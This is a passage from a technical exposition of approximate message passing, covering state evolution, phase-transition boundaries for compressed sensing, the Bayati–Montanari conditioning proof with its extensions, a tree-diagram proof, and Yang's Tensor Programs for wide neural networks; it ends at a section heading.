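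Kabashima applied the central limit theorem to the messages and then expanded them around their common part. The resulting update includes a fraction of the quantity computed one step earlier. That fraction contains the average of $1-m_k^2$, where $m_k$ is the current estimate of bit $k$. Since $1-m_k^2$ is the derivative of $\tanh$, this is an Onsager term of the same form as $b_t$. The number of operations per update falls to the order of the square of the number of users, about the same as for the standard detector of the time.

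The fixed points of Kabashima's algorithm solve the TAP equation for this system. He also tried iterating that equation directly, using the latest estimate throughout. In 10,000 simulated transmissions with 1,000 users and 2,000 received samples, his algorithm converged considerably faster than the standard detector, while the direct iteration was useless despite having the same fixed points. He explained that the direct iteration fails to cancel the self-reactions from past states while the estimates are still changing. Bolthausen's use of the earlier iterate solves this problem for spin glasses. *Improved message passing for inference in densely connected systems* (Neirotti and Saad, 2005) extended Kabashima's approach to cases in which the set of solutions breaks up into separate pieces.

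### State evolution

AMP is easy to analyse because the input to the threshold function has a simple form at every step. According to Donoho and colleagues,

$$x^t+A^\top z^t\;\approx\;x_0+\tau_t\,Z ,$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The algorithm sees the true signal plus fresh-looking noise. The noise comes from the errors in all the other coordinates, which leak into coordinate $i$ through the random matrix. Let $\sigma_t^2=\frac1N\|x^t-x_0\|^2$ be the mean squared error of the estimate. The leaked noise has variance $\tau_t^2=\frac1n\|x^t-x_0\|^2=\sigma_t^2/\delta$, so taking half as many measurements doubles it.

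The next error is then the error of soft thresholding applied to one noisy number:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\eta(X+\tau_tZ;\theta_t)-X\big)^2\Big],\qquad\tau_t^2=\frac{\sigma_t^2}\delta ,$$

where $X$ is a random coordinate of the signal and $Z$ is now a single Gaussian number. This recursion is state evolution. It replaces an algorithm on thousands of coordinates with a sequence of single numbers, as Bolthausen's overlaps $\rho_k$ do for the TAP iteration.

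Consider 1,000 unknowns, 500 measurements and 100 nonzeros equal to $\pm1$, and set the threshold at 1.14 times the noise level, $\theta_t=1.14\,\tau_t$. The recursion gives:

| Step $t$ | Mean squared error $\sigma_t^2$ | Noise level $\tau_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.0584 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.0372 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.0244 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.0160 | 0.179 |

From here on the error shrinks by about 34% per step, and the root mean squared error falls below $10^{-3}$ in fewer than 30 steps. This geometric decay is much faster than the guarantees for rival methods such as FISTA, an accelerated form of iterative thresholding whose error bound falls only like $1/t^2$.

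For plain thresholding the recursion gives wrong answers. Donoho and colleagues blame the strong dependence between the entries of $x^t$ after the first iteration, and the AMP formula lets us see what this dependence does. In the first step the two algorithms are identical, and their common input is $A^\top y=x_0+w_0$, with Gaussian noise $w_0$. In the second step the plain residual lacks the term $b_1z^0=b_1y$. If the AMP input is $x_0+w_1$, the plain input must be

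$$x_0+w_1-b_1A^\top y=(1-b_1)\,x_0+w_1-b_1w_0 .$$

In the example, the first estimate has about 315 nonzero coordinates, 229 of them false alarms, so $b_1=315/500=0.63$. The input to plain thresholding therefore contains the signal at 37% of its true height, plus old noise that should already have been removed.

### The boundary between success and failure

State evolution predicts exact recovery if $\sigma_t^2$ tends to zero from its starting value. Donoho and colleagues showed that the map from $\sigma_t^2$ to $\sigma_{t+1}^2$ is concave when the threshold is a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the noise level. A concave curve that starts at the origin with slope below 1 stays below the diagonal, so whether $\sigma_t^2$ tends to zero depends only on the slope at zero.

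That slope is easy to compute. When the noise is very small, every nonzero coordinate lies far above the threshold. The estimate is then off by the noise and by the amount $\alpha\tau$ that the threshold subtracts, which gives an average squared error of $\tau^2(1+\alpha^2)$. A coordinate whose true value is zero contributes $\tau^2M(\alpha)$, with

$$M(\alpha)=\mathbb E\big[\eta(Z;\alpha)^2\big]=2\big[(1+\alpha^2)\Phi(-\alpha)-\alpha\,\phi(\alpha)\big],$$

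where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. A share $\rho\delta=k/N$ of the coordinates is nonzero and $\tau^2=\sigma^2/\delta$, so the slope is

$$\frac1\delta\Big[\rho\delta\,(1+\alpha^2)+(1-\rho\delta)\,M(\alpha)\Big].$$

Setting it to 1, solving for $\rho$ and choosing the best threshold gives the boundary:

$$\rho_{\rm SE}(\delta)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\frac{1-M(\alpha)/\delta}{1+\alpha^2-M(\alpha)} .$$

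The distribution of the nonzero values has dropped out. Only their number matters.

At $\delta=0.5$ the maximum lies near $\alpha=0.88$. There $M(\alpha)=0.1955$, and the formula gives $(1-0.391)/(1.774-0.196)=0.386$. With 1,000 unknowns and 500 measurements, the boundary is therefore at about 193 nonzeros. For other numbers of measurements, the same calculation gives:

| Measurements $n$ (of $N=1{,}000$ unknowns) | Best threshold $\alpha$ | Boundary $\rho_{\rm SE}$ | Largest recoverable $k$ |
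|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 | 0.189 | 19 |
| 250 | 1.29 | 0.267 | 67 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.386 | 193 |
| 750 | 0.55 | 0.534 | 400 |

On the boundary, with the best threshold, setting the derivative in $\alpha$ to zero shows that the estimate has $n$ nonzero coordinates on average. The Onsager coefficient $b_t$ is then 1, which is larger than where recovery is easier.

For signals known to be nonnegative, one uses a one-sided threshold. The factor 2 in $M$ becomes 1, and the boundary at $\delta=0.5$ rises to 0.558, or 279 nonzeros. A third kind of signal takes values in $[-1,1]$ and has at most $k$ coordinates strictly between the endpoints. Its boundary is $\rho=2-1/\delta$ for $\delta>0.5$ and zero otherwise, so knowing the bounds helps only when there are more than half as many measurements as unknowns.

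Donoho and colleagues found that the formula for sparse signals agrees to within numerical precision, for every $\delta$, with the very different-looking expressions from polytope geometry. They proved the agreement only for $\delta\to0$, where both boundaries behave like $1/(2\log(1/\delta))$, and for the signals bounded in $[-1,1]$. They also proved that, in the limit $\delta\to0$, no other function in place of the soft threshold gives a higher boundary when nothing is known about the nonzero values. If the distribution of the signal is known, the natural function to use is the average value of $X$ given $X+\tau_tZ$.

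### The experiments

To test the boundary, Donoho and colleagues ran AMP for 1,000 iterations on signals of length $N=1{,}000$. For each $\delta$, they generated 50 random problems at each value of $\rho$ on a grid. They placed the observed boundary where half of the reconstructions had a root mean squared error of at most $10^{-3}$. For all three kinds of signal, the observed curve matched the theoretical one to within statistical precision, and hence also matched the boundary for linear programming.

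They compared AMP with the best results from the earlier tuning study, which covered iterative soft and hard thresholding, orthogonal matching pursuit (which adds one coordinate at a time), and a family of two-stage methods. All of these had lower boundaries than AMP, the only fast method in the comparison to match linear programming.

They also checked state evolution step by step. In one test with 5,000 unknowns, 1,500 measurements and 225 nonzeros, they tracked the mean squared error, the share of nonzeros that the algorithm missed and the share of zeros that it wrongly kept, each averaged over 200 random problems. In most panels the measured and predicted curves overlap almost completely. The values of the nonzeros should not matter in theory, and runs with $\pm1$, uniform, Gaussian and heavy-tailed Cauchy values gave very similar success rates. Matrices with $\pm1$ entries and randomly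 chosen rows of a Fourier matrix gave comparable boundaries.

In a second companion paper, Donoho and colleagues tested state evolution on the lasso without running AMP. They used a standard lasso solver on 200 random problems with 500 unknowns for each of 147 combinations of signal type, $\delta$ and $\lambda$. The errors varied by more than a factor of ten across combinations, and state evolution predicted them accurately. Because AMP and the solver have the same solutions, state evolution describes the lasso estimator as well as the algorithm.

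AMP was also fast compared with LARS, the iterative method whose success boundary came closest to that of linear programming. On a problem with 16,384 unknowns, 6,560 measurements and 1,080 nonzeros, AMP took 0.45 seconds and LARS took 27.3. With only 80 nonzeros and 820 measurements, AMP took 1.32 seconds and LARS 1.51, because the running time of LARS grows with the number of nonzeros. The number of AMP iterations stayed almost constant as $N$ grew from about 1,000 to 262,000, as state evolution predicts.

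Despite this strong evidence, Donoho and colleagues stated the correctness of state evolution as a hypothesis. A similar recursion, density evolution, was already standard for error-correcting codes. It is justified there because the graph is sparse and random, so the neighborhood of any node looks like a tree and messages do not return for a long time. In the complete bipartite graph, a message can return to its sender after four edges, so a proof had to deal directly with the reuse of the matrix. Bayati and Montanari gave one using Gaussian conditioning, which they had learned from a talk by Bolthausen in September 2009.

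## The proof of state evolution by Bayati and Montanari (2011)

Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution for Gaussian matrices, and for a slightly harder problem in which the measurements contain noise: $y=Ax_0+w$, where the entries of $w$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The noise adds a constant to the recursion:

$$\tau_0^2=\sigma_w^2+\frac{\mathbb E X^2}{\delta},\qquad \tau_{t+1}^2=\sigma_w^2+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\eta_t(X+\tau_tZ)-X\big)^2\Big].$$

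### The theorem

Take a sequence of problems of growing size, with $n/N$ tending to $\delta$. The matrix $A$ has independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, and the distribution of the signal's coordinates approaches that of a random number $X$. Each $\eta_t$ is Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than a constant times the change in its input. Then for every fixed number of steps $t$, and every test function $\psi$ in a certain class, almost surely

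$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi\big(x_i^{t+1},x_{0,i}\big)=\mathbb E\,\psi\big(\eta_t(X+\tau_tZ),\,X\big).$$

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random draws, so a single large problem follows the prediction, without averaging over many problems.

The test function decides what the average measures. With $\psi(a,b)=(a-b)^2$ it is the mean squared error, the quantity one most wants to predict. This function is not Lipschitz, because a square gets steeper without limit. Bayati and Montanari therefore allow pseudo-Lipschitz functions, whose steepness may grow like a power of the distance from the origin. A function $\psi$ is pseudo-Lipschitz of order $k$ if, for some constant $L$,

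$$|\psi(u)-\psi(v)|\le L\,\big(1+\|u\|^{k-1}+\|v\|^{k-1}\big)\,\|u-v\| .$$

The squared error has order 2. If $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the values of $a-b$ at the points $u$ and $v$, then $|d_u^2-d_v^2|=|d_u+d_v|\,|d_u-d_v|\le 2(\|u\|+\|v\|)\,\|u-v\|$. A larger $k$ requires a stronger assumption on the signal and the noise, whose moments must stay bounded up to order $2k-2$. For the mean squared error, $k=2$, so this only requires a finite variance.

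The soft threshold is Lipschitz, and so is the $\tanh$ in Kabashima's radio receiver. The theorem does not cover a receiver that rounds every estimate to $\pm1$ at each iteration, because the sign function jumps at 0. Test functions must also be continuous, so the theorem gives no direct prediction for the share of coordinates that AMP sets exactly to zero, which Donoho and colleagues had also tracked.

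### Too many short cycles

The tree argument behind density evolution fails for the complete bipartite graph, which has about 62 billion cycles of length four when there are 1,000 unknowns and 500 measurements.

Bayati and Montanari point out that the dense graph in AMP cannot be replaced by a sparse one. All the entries of $A$ are of order $1/\sqrt n$, and no small subset of them dominates the sums. The replacement does work in the random assignment problem, where one pairs workers with jobs at random costs. The graph of possible pairs is also complete there, but the optimal assignment uses only low-cost pairs, so one can delete all the others, and what remains looks like a tree.

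### A new matrix in every round

State evolution is easy to derive for an imaginary procedure that draws a new matrix $A(t)$ in each round, takes new measurements $y^t=A(t)x_0+w$ and leaves out the Onsager term. Substituting the residual into the rule for the estimate gives

$$x^{t+1}=\eta_t\Big(x_0+A(t)^\top w+\big(I-A(t)^\top A(t)\big)(x^t-x_0)\Big).$$

The entries of $I-A(t)^\top A(t)$ are nearly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance about $1/n$, and any two of them are nearly independent. The last term is therefore Gaussian noise with variance $\|x^t-x_0\|^2/n$ in each coordinate. The term $A(t)^\top w$ adds variance $\|w\|^2/n\approx\sigma_w^2$. The two variances sum to $\tau_t^2$, which gives the recursion.

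The argument needs independence in one step, where it treats the error $x^t-x_0$ as a fixed vector multiplied by a random matrix. If every round uses the same matrix $A$, this is correct in the first round, because the error is then $-x_0$, but from the second round on the error depends on $A$. Bayati and Montanari therefore have to calculate what this dependence contributes and show that the Onsager term cancels it exactly.

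### Conditioning on products from both sides

It helps to follow the errors instead of the estimates. Let $q^t=x^t-x_0$ be the error of the estimate, $m^t=-z^t$ the residual with its sign changed, $h^{t+1}=x_0-(x^t+A^\top z^t)$ the noise in the input to the threshold function (again with its sign changed), and $u^t=w-z^t$. The algorithm then takes a symmetrical form:

$$u^t=Aq^t-\lambda_tm^{t-1},\quad m^t=g_t(u^t),\qquad h^{t+1}=A^\top m^t-\xi_tq^t,\quad q^{t+1}=f_{t+1}(h^{t+1}).$$

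The functions act on each coordinate and may also depend on $w$ or $x_0$. The coefficient $\xi_t$ is the average of $g_t'$, and $\lambda_t$ is the average of $f_t'$ divided by $\delta$. Both halves of a round have an Onsager term. For AMP, $g_t(u)=u-w$, so $\xi_t=1$, and the term $\xi_tq^t$ corresponds to the $x^t$ that iterative thresholding already includes. The term $\lambda_tm^{t-1}$ equals $b_tz^{t-1}$, which Donoho and colleagues added.

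After some rounds we know the products $Y=AQ$ and $X=A^\top M$, where the columns of $Q$ are the earlier vectors $q$ and the columns of $M$ the earlier vectors $m$. The one-sided conditioning formula covers $AQ=Y$ alone. For both constraints, let $P_Q$ and $P_M$ be the projections onto the spans of the columns of $Q$ and $M$, and write $P^\perp=I-P$. Then

$$A=AP_Q+P_MA-P_MAP_Q+P_M^\perp AP_Q^\perp .$$

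The constraints determine the first three terms. The fourth has zero covariance with them, because $P_Q^\perp P_Q=0$ and $P_M^\perp P_M=0$, and for Gaussian numbers this implies independence. So, given the constraints,

$$A\;\overset d=\;Y(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top+M(M^\top M)^{-1}X^\top-M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top Y(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top+P_M^\perp\tilde AP_Q^\perp,$$

where $\tilde A$ is a fresh copy of $A$. The third term corrects for double counting, since the first two both contain the part of $A$ between the spans of $M$ and $Q$. Bayati and Montanari find the known part in another way, as the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries that satisfies all the equations.

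### The first two rounds

The first product is $u^0=Aq^0$ with the fixed vector $q^0=-x_0$, so its coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $\|q^0\|^2/n$. Next comes $A^\top m^0$, where $m^0=g_0(u^0)$ depends on $A$. Given $Aq^0=u^0$, the conditioning formula yields

$$A^\top m^0\overset d=\frac{u^0\cdot m^0}{\|q^0\|^2}\,q^0+P_{q^0}^\perp\tilde A^\top m^0 .$$

By the Gaussian identity $\mathbb E[Zf(Z)]=\mathbb E[f'(Z)]$, the inner product $u^0\cdot m^0$ is close to $\|q^0\|^2\,\xi_0$. The first term is then approximately $\xi_0q^0$, which the recursion subtracts. This leaves $h^1\approx\tilde A^\top m^0$, since the projection removes only one of $N$ directions and hardly changes any coordinate. Therefore $h^1$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\|m^0\|^2/n$.

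The second round needs the two-sided formula. We know $Aq^0=u^0$ and $A^\top m^0=h^1+\xi_0q^0$, and want $Aq^1$. Split $q^1=\beta q^0+q_\perp$, with $q_\perp$ orthogonal to $q^0$. The part along $q^0$ gives $\beta u^0$. For $q_\perp$, the first and third terms of the formula vanish, which leaves

$$Aq^1\overset d=\beta u^0+\frac{h^1\cdot q_\perp}{\|m^0\|^2}\,m^0+P_{m^0}^\perp\tilde Aq_\perp .$$

Since $h^1$ is nearly uncorrelated with $q^0$, we can replace $h^1\cdot q_\perp$ by $h^1\cdot q^1$. The vector $q^1$ is a function of $h^1$, so the Gaussian identity applies again. It gives $N$ times the variance $\|m^0\|^2/n$ times the average of $f_1'$. After division by $\|m^0\|^2$, the coefficient of $m^0$ is the average of $f_1'$ times $N/n=1/\delta$, which is $\lambda_1$. The Onsager term cancels it, and

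$$u^1\approx\beta u^0+\tilde Aq_\perp .$$

This is old noise plus fresh noise, with total variance $(\beta^2\|q^0\|^2+\|q_\perp\|^2)/n=\|q^1\|^2/n$, as state evolution requires.

In the earlier example with 1,000 unknowns, 500 measurements, 100 nonzeros and no measurement noise, the cancelled vector $\lambda_1m^0$ has an average squared coordinate of $0.63^2\times0.2=0.079$, compared with 0.117 for the noise $u^1$. The fresh-matrix argument therefore leaves out a term whose mean square is about two thirds that of the noise.

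### The induction

For later rounds, the proof alternates between the two halves, assuming at each stage that everything holds for all the earlier vectors. At round $t$ the known part of $Aq^t$ contains every earlier $m$, but the algorithm subtracts only a multiple of the latest one. This is enough because the terms in the older ones cancel. To see this, write $q^t=\sum_s\beta_sq^s+q_\perp$. The same calculation as in the second round shows that $Aq_\perp$ contributes $\lambda_tm^{t-1}-\sum_s\beta_s\lambda_sm^{s-1}$. Since $Aq^s=u^s+\lambda_sm^{s-1}$, the rest of $q^t$ contributes $\sum_s\beta_s\lambda_sm^{s-1}$. The two sums cancel, leaving $\lambda_tm^{t-1}$ as the only $m$ term, and the Onsager term removes it.

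The induction must also prove that averages of test functions over all the iterates so far converge, because each new step uses this as its law of large numbers. It also has to show that no new vector comes too close to a linear combination of the old ones, because the formula inverts $Q^\top Q$ and $M^\top M$. The randomness of the latest Gaussian vector helps here, since a function that varies with it cannot be a linear combination of functions of the earlier vectors. Each step adds an error that vanishes as $N$ grows. The sum of these errors is only guaranteed to vanish for a fixed number of steps, so the theorem does not cover a number of steps that grows with $N$.

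The induction also gives the covariance between the noise at different steps. The covariance of $h^{r+1}$ and $h^{s+1}$ is the average of the products of corresponding coordinates of $m^r$ and $m^s$, which is generally not zero. If AMP used a new matrix at each step, the noise would instead be independent across steps. The Onsager term gives the noise the same variance at each step as new matrices would, but it does not remove the correlation between steps.

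### A linear example

Bayati and Montanari illustrate the theorem with a signal whose coordinates are independent Gaussians of variance $v^2$. The best function is then a simple shrinkage, $\eta_t(x)=c_tx$ with $c_t=v^2/(v^2+\tau_t^2)$, and state evolution becomes

$$\tau_{t+1}^2=\sigma_w^2+\frac1\delta\,\frac{v^2\tau_t^2}{v^2+\tau_t^2}.$$

Setting $\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t$ gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution,

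$$\tau_\infty^2=\tfrac12\Big(s+\sqrt{s^2+4\sigma_w^2v^2}\Big),\qquad s=\sigma_w^2+\frac{1-\delta}\delta\,v^2 .$$

Take $v^2=1$, half as many measurements as unknowns, and noise variance $0.1$. Then $s=1.1$ and $\tau_\infty^2=\frac12(1.1+\sqrt{1.61})\approx1.184$.

| Step $t$ | Noise variance $\tau_t^2$ | Shrinkage factor $c_t$ | Mean squared error of $x^t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.100 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
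| 1 | 1.455 | 0.407 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 1.285 | 0.438 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.449 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 1.201 | 0.454 | 0.551 |
| Limit | 1.184 | 0.458 | 0.542 |

Most of the remaining error is unavoidable, because 500 measurements of 1,000 unknowns give no information about half of the directions in the signal space. This alone adds 0.5 to the error.

No method can do better than this limit. At a fixed point the residual rule gives $(1-c/\delta)z=y-Ax$, and the shrinkage rule gives $x=(v^2/\tau_\infty^2)A^\top z$. The equation for $\tau_\infty$ is equivalent to $\tau_\infty^2(1-c/\delta)=\sigma_w^2$, so together they give $x=(v^2/\sigma_w^2)\,A^\top(y-Ax)$. The solution is the mean of the signal given the data, which is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. Bayati and Montanari checked the error against a 1999 formula that Tse and Hanly, and separately Verdú and Shamai, had derived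 from the Marchenko-Pastur law for the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. They add that one can reverse the argument and derive that law from state evolution.

The eigenvalues also show what happens without the Onsager term. For large $N$, the nonzero eigenvalues $\mu$ of $A^\top A$ fill the interval between $(1-\sqrt{1/\delta})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{1/\delta})^2$, here from 0.17 to 5.83. With $c=0.458$, the plain iteration multiplies the deviation from its fixed point by $c(1-\mu)$ in each step. At the upper end this is $-2.2$, so the iteration diverges. With the Onsager coefficient $b=c/\delta=0.916$, the deviations are combinations of powers $r^t$ with

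$$r^2-(b+c-c\mu)\,r+bc=0 .$$

For every $\mu$ inside the interval, the roots are complex and have modulus $\sqrt{bc}\approx0.65$. In directions where $\mu=0$, the deviation shrinks by the factor $c$. AMP therefore converges in every direction, as Bolthausen's iteration does near $m=0$ at every temperature above the transition.

### From one algorithm to a family

The proof does not need the compressed sensing problem. Bayati and Montanari also state a version for a symmetric matrix and an arbitrary Lipschitz function. In its general form, each step may use all the earlier iterates:

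$$x^{t+1}=Af_t(x^t,\dots,x^0)-\sum_{s=1}^tb_{t,s}\,f_{s-1}(x^{s-1},\dots,x^0),\qquad b_{t,s}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i^s}.$$

Here $A$ is an $n\times n$ symmetric matrix with entries of variance $1/n$, and $\partial f_t/\partial x_i^s$ is the derivative with respect to the iterate of step $s$, evaluated at coordinate $i$. Each past iterate that enters $f_t$ contributes one Onsager term, which is a multiple of the vector that $A$ multiplied to produce that iterate. As $n\to\infty$, the values of a coordinate at different steps are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, and the covariance of steps $s+1$ and $t+1$ is the average of $f_sf_t$. Bolthausen's scheme is the case $f(x)=\tanh(h+\beta x)$ with an initial vector of the right size.

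This form covers iterations without an Onsager term. The product $Af_t$ equals $x^{t+1}$ plus known multiples of earlier vectors, so one can rewrite any alternation of matrix products and coordinatewise functions as an AMP iteration with memory.

Javanmard and Montanari (2012), in *State Evolution for General Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, replaced each coordinate of the iterate with a row of $q$ numbers, where $q$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. The Onsager coefficient becomes a $q\times q$ matrix, the average Jacobian, and state evolution tracks a $q\times q$ covariance matrix instead of a single variance. The symmetric case includes the rectangular one, because one can place $A$ and $A^\top$ in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix and choose functions that are zero on one block in every other step.

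Their theorem proved a conjecture of Rangan, who had extended AMP to measurements that are nonlinear or random functions of $Ax_0$. It also covers matrices made of blocks whose entries have different variances. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) had used such matrices, with the larger variances in a band along the diagonal, and tracked one error for each block. With these matrices, recovery works with barely more measurements than nonzeros if the algorithm knows the distribution of the signal and the nonzero values have a continuous distribution. With 500 measurements, the limit rises from 193 nonzeros for soft thresholding to nearly 500.

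The functions also had to treat each coordinate separately. A good image filter does not, because it compares each pixel with its neighbors. *State Evolution for Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions* (2017) removes this restriction for Lipschitz functions. The proof first analyzes an auxiliary iteration and then shows that AMP stays close to it. To avoid degenerate cases, it perturbs the functions slightly and lets the perturbation shrink to zero. The Gaussian assumption matters more for non-separable functions. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) gives an example where state evolution fails for non-Gaussian random entries.

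AMP also became a tool for proving results about estimators that are usually computed by other methods. Because AMP's fixed points are the solutions of the lasso, Bayati and Montanari were able to use state evolution to prove the formula for the lasso's error that Donoho and colleagues had tested numerically. The strategy is to design an AMP iteration that converges to the object of interest and then use state evolution to derive that object's properties.

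### Trees instead of conditioning

Conditioning proves state evolution but hides the physicists' reasoning, in which messages behave as if they travelled on a tree. In *Fourier Analysis of Iterative Algorithms*, Chris Jones and Lucas Pesenti give a proof that follows this reasoning closely. They take a symmetric matrix $A$ and polynomial functions, so every iterate is a polynomial in the entries of $A$. They then group the products of entries by shape, treating a product such as $A_{ij}A_{jk}$ as a graph with an edge for each factor. A diagram is the sum of all products with the same graph. Different vertices stand for different indices, and one vertex, the root, stands for the coordinate $i$ of interest.

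A diagram with $V$ vertices and $E$ distinct edges is a sum of about $n^{V-1}$ products with random signs, each of size $n^{-E/2}$, so it is of order $n^{(V-1-E)/2}$. A tree has $E=V-1$ edges and is of order 1. Every additional edge closes a cycle and makes the sum smaller by a factor $\sqrt n$. Diagrams with cycles therefore vanish in the limit, even though individual products with the same number of edges are equally large with or without a cycle. If an edge appears twice and leads to a vertex with no other edges, the squares of its entries add up to 1, so one can delete it.

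The remaining trees have simple limits. Trees with a single branch at the root become independent Gaussians. Trees with several branches become Hermite polynomials of these Gaussians, which are the polynomials $1$, $Z$, $Z^2-1$ and so on that are uncorrelated with one another. For example, let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones and $Z_i=(A\mathbf 1)_i=\sum_jA_{ij}$. Then

$$Z_i^2=\sum_{j\ne k}A_{ij}A_{ik}+\sum_jA_{ij}^2 .$$

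The last sum tends to 1, so the tree with two branches tends to $Z_i^2-1$.

The Onsager term appears when we multiply by $A$ again. Multiplication lengthens a tree by one edge at the root. If the tree has a single branch, the new edge can also retrace the existing one, and the squared entries then shorten the tree by one edge. A tree with several branches cannot shorten in this way. When we multiply $f(Z)=c_0+c_1Z+c_2(Z^2-1)+\dots$ by $A$, only the term $c_1Z$ therefore has a part that retraces an edge. This part is $c_1\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector that produced $Z$ and $c_1=\mathbb E[Zf(Z)]=\mathbb E[f'(Z)]$ is the Onsager coefficient. AMP subtracts it, and the remaining part is always Gaussian.

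The authors apply this to $A(A\mathbf 1)^2$, with the square taken in each coordinate. Since $Z^2=(Z^2-1)+1$ has no term in $Z$, the product has no component along $\mathbf 1$, and it is the sum of two independent Gaussians with variances 2 and 1. The total variance of 3 equals $\mathbb E Z^4$, the variance that a new matrix would give.

The main simplification is in how the proof handles the build-up of errors over several steps, a question that Donoho and colleagues had left open. Every neglected term has a diagram with a cycle or an edge of multiplicity above two, which later steps cannot remove, so these terms stay negligible. Each approximation in the physicists' derivation then becomes an exact statement about which diagrams to drop, and Jones and Pesenti use this to prove that the algorithm with $n^2$ messages and AMP agree in the limit. The proof does not require Gaussian entries.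 It also applies directly to iterations without an Onsager term, whose limits are polynomials in Gaussians and need not be Gaussian.

These results come with restrictions. The soft threshold and $\tanh$ are not polynomials, and approximating them by polynomials controls only the average error, not the error in each coordinate. The main results hold for a fixed number of steps, like the theorem of Bayati and Montanari. For one linear iteration, a power method with the backward step removed, Jones and Pesenti extend the tree approximation to a number of steps that grows like a small power of $n$. For longer runs, they find that the Gaussian limits of single diagrams already fail when the diagrams have about $\log n$ edges, and that the tree approximation itself seems to break down after about $\sqrt n$ steps.

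## Tensor Programs: the conditioning argument applied to neural network computations

AMP multiplies by one random matrix in a fixed pattern. A neural network contains many random matrices and may reuse some of them. It may also have connections that carry a vector past several layers, and computing its gradients requires running the computation backwards. Yang describes the earlier theory of wide networks as needing a new paper for each architecture, first for fully connected networks, then for convolutional networks and each later invention, and he doubted that theory would ever catch up with new designs.

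Yang's solution rests on two observations. Practically every computation in deep learning consists of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each coordinate separately. If the matrices are random and large, the coordinates of any vector in the computation behave like independent draws from one distribution, so a single random variable can represent the whole vector. Yang developed this approach in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, where he credits the proofs to "a Gaussian conditioning technique first used in Bolthausen (2012)".

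### A network written as a program

A tensor program starts from some random vectors of length $n$ and some $n\times n$ Gaussian random matrices. The entries of a matrix $W$ are independent, with variance $\sigma_W^2/n$ for a constant $\sigma_W$. Each line of the program then creates one new vector, in one of two ways:

- apply a function of $k$ arguments to $k$ earlier vectors, coordinate by coordinate;
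- multiply an earlier vector by one of the matrices or by its transpose.

For a network with two hidden layers and output weights $v$, the forward and backward passes are

$$\begin{aligned}
&x^1=\varphi(h^1),\qquad h^2=W^2x^1,\qquad x^2=\varphi(h^2),\\
&dh^2=v\odot\varphi'(h^2),\qquad dx^1=(W^2)^\top dh^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The initial vectors are $h^1$ and $v$. The first weight matrix does not appear because the network's input $\xi$ has a fixed dimension as $n$ grows. The product $h^1=W^1\xi$ has independent Gaussian coordinates, so it can be an initial vector. A second input adds another initial vector, correlated with $h^1$.

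Recurrent and convolutional networks need only more lines in the program. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, uses the same matrix at every step. A convolutional network has one vector for each pixel and one matrix for each position in the filter. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector using the mean and spread of its coordinates, does not fit the two operations because it needs an average over all $n$ coordinates. To handle layer normalisation and attention, Yang extended the language so that a program can compute such averages and pass them to later functions as parameters.

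### One random variable for each vector

For every vector $x$ in the program we define a random variable $Z^x$, which represents a typical coordinate of $x$. The variables of different vectors can be correlated, just as coordinate $i$ of one vector can be correlated with coordinate $i$ of another. Four rules define these variables, one line of the program at a time.

**Initial vectors.** Their variables are jointly Gaussian, with whatever means and covariances the user chose.

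**Functions.** Applying a function to the vectors means applying it to the variables:

$$Z^{\varphi(x^1,\dots,x^k)}=\varphi\big(Z^{x^1},\dots,Z^{x^k}\big).$$

**Matrix products, Gaussian part.** The variable of a product has two parts, $Z^{Wx}=\hat Z^{Wx}+\dot Z^{Wx}$. The first part is Gaussian with mean 0, and for any two products with the same matrix

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat Z^{Wx},\hat Z^{Wy}\big)=\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb E\big[Z^xZ^y\big].$$

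It is independent of the initial variables and of the Gaussian parts of any other matrix, where $W^\top$ counts as a different matrix from $W$.

**Matrix products, correction term.** The second part is

$$\dot Z^{Wx}=\sigma_W^2\sum_y Z^y\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial Z^x}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top y}}\right],$$

where the sum runs over all vectors $y$ that the program has already multiplied by $W^\top$. The derivative makes sense because the rules build $Z^x$ as a function of initial variables and Gaussian parts.

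The Gaussian part is what we would get if $W^\top$ and $W$ were independent. The correction term accounts for all the dependence between them. If no earlier line has used $W^\top$, the sum in the correction term is empty and the product is Gaussian.

A heuristic in the manuscript, which closely resembles the cavity method, shows why the correction has this form. Take $W^\top F(Wy)$, where $F$ is a smooth function and $y$ does not depend on $W$. Coordinate $i$ is $\sum_jW_{ji}F\big((Wy)_j\big)$, and the entry $W_{ji}$ also appears inside $(Wy)_j$, where it multiplies $y_i$. Let $r_j$ be $(Wy)_j$ without that one contribution. Putting it back to first order gives

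$$\sum_jW_{ji}F\big((Wy)_j\big)\approx\sum_jW_{ji}F(r_j)+y_i\sum_jW_{ji}^2F'(r_j).$$

As in the product $A^\top Av$ of the background section, the first sum is Gaussian and the squares in the second sum cannot cancel. The second sum tends to $\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb E[F']$, as the correction rule gives for a single earlier vector.

### Functions with jumps

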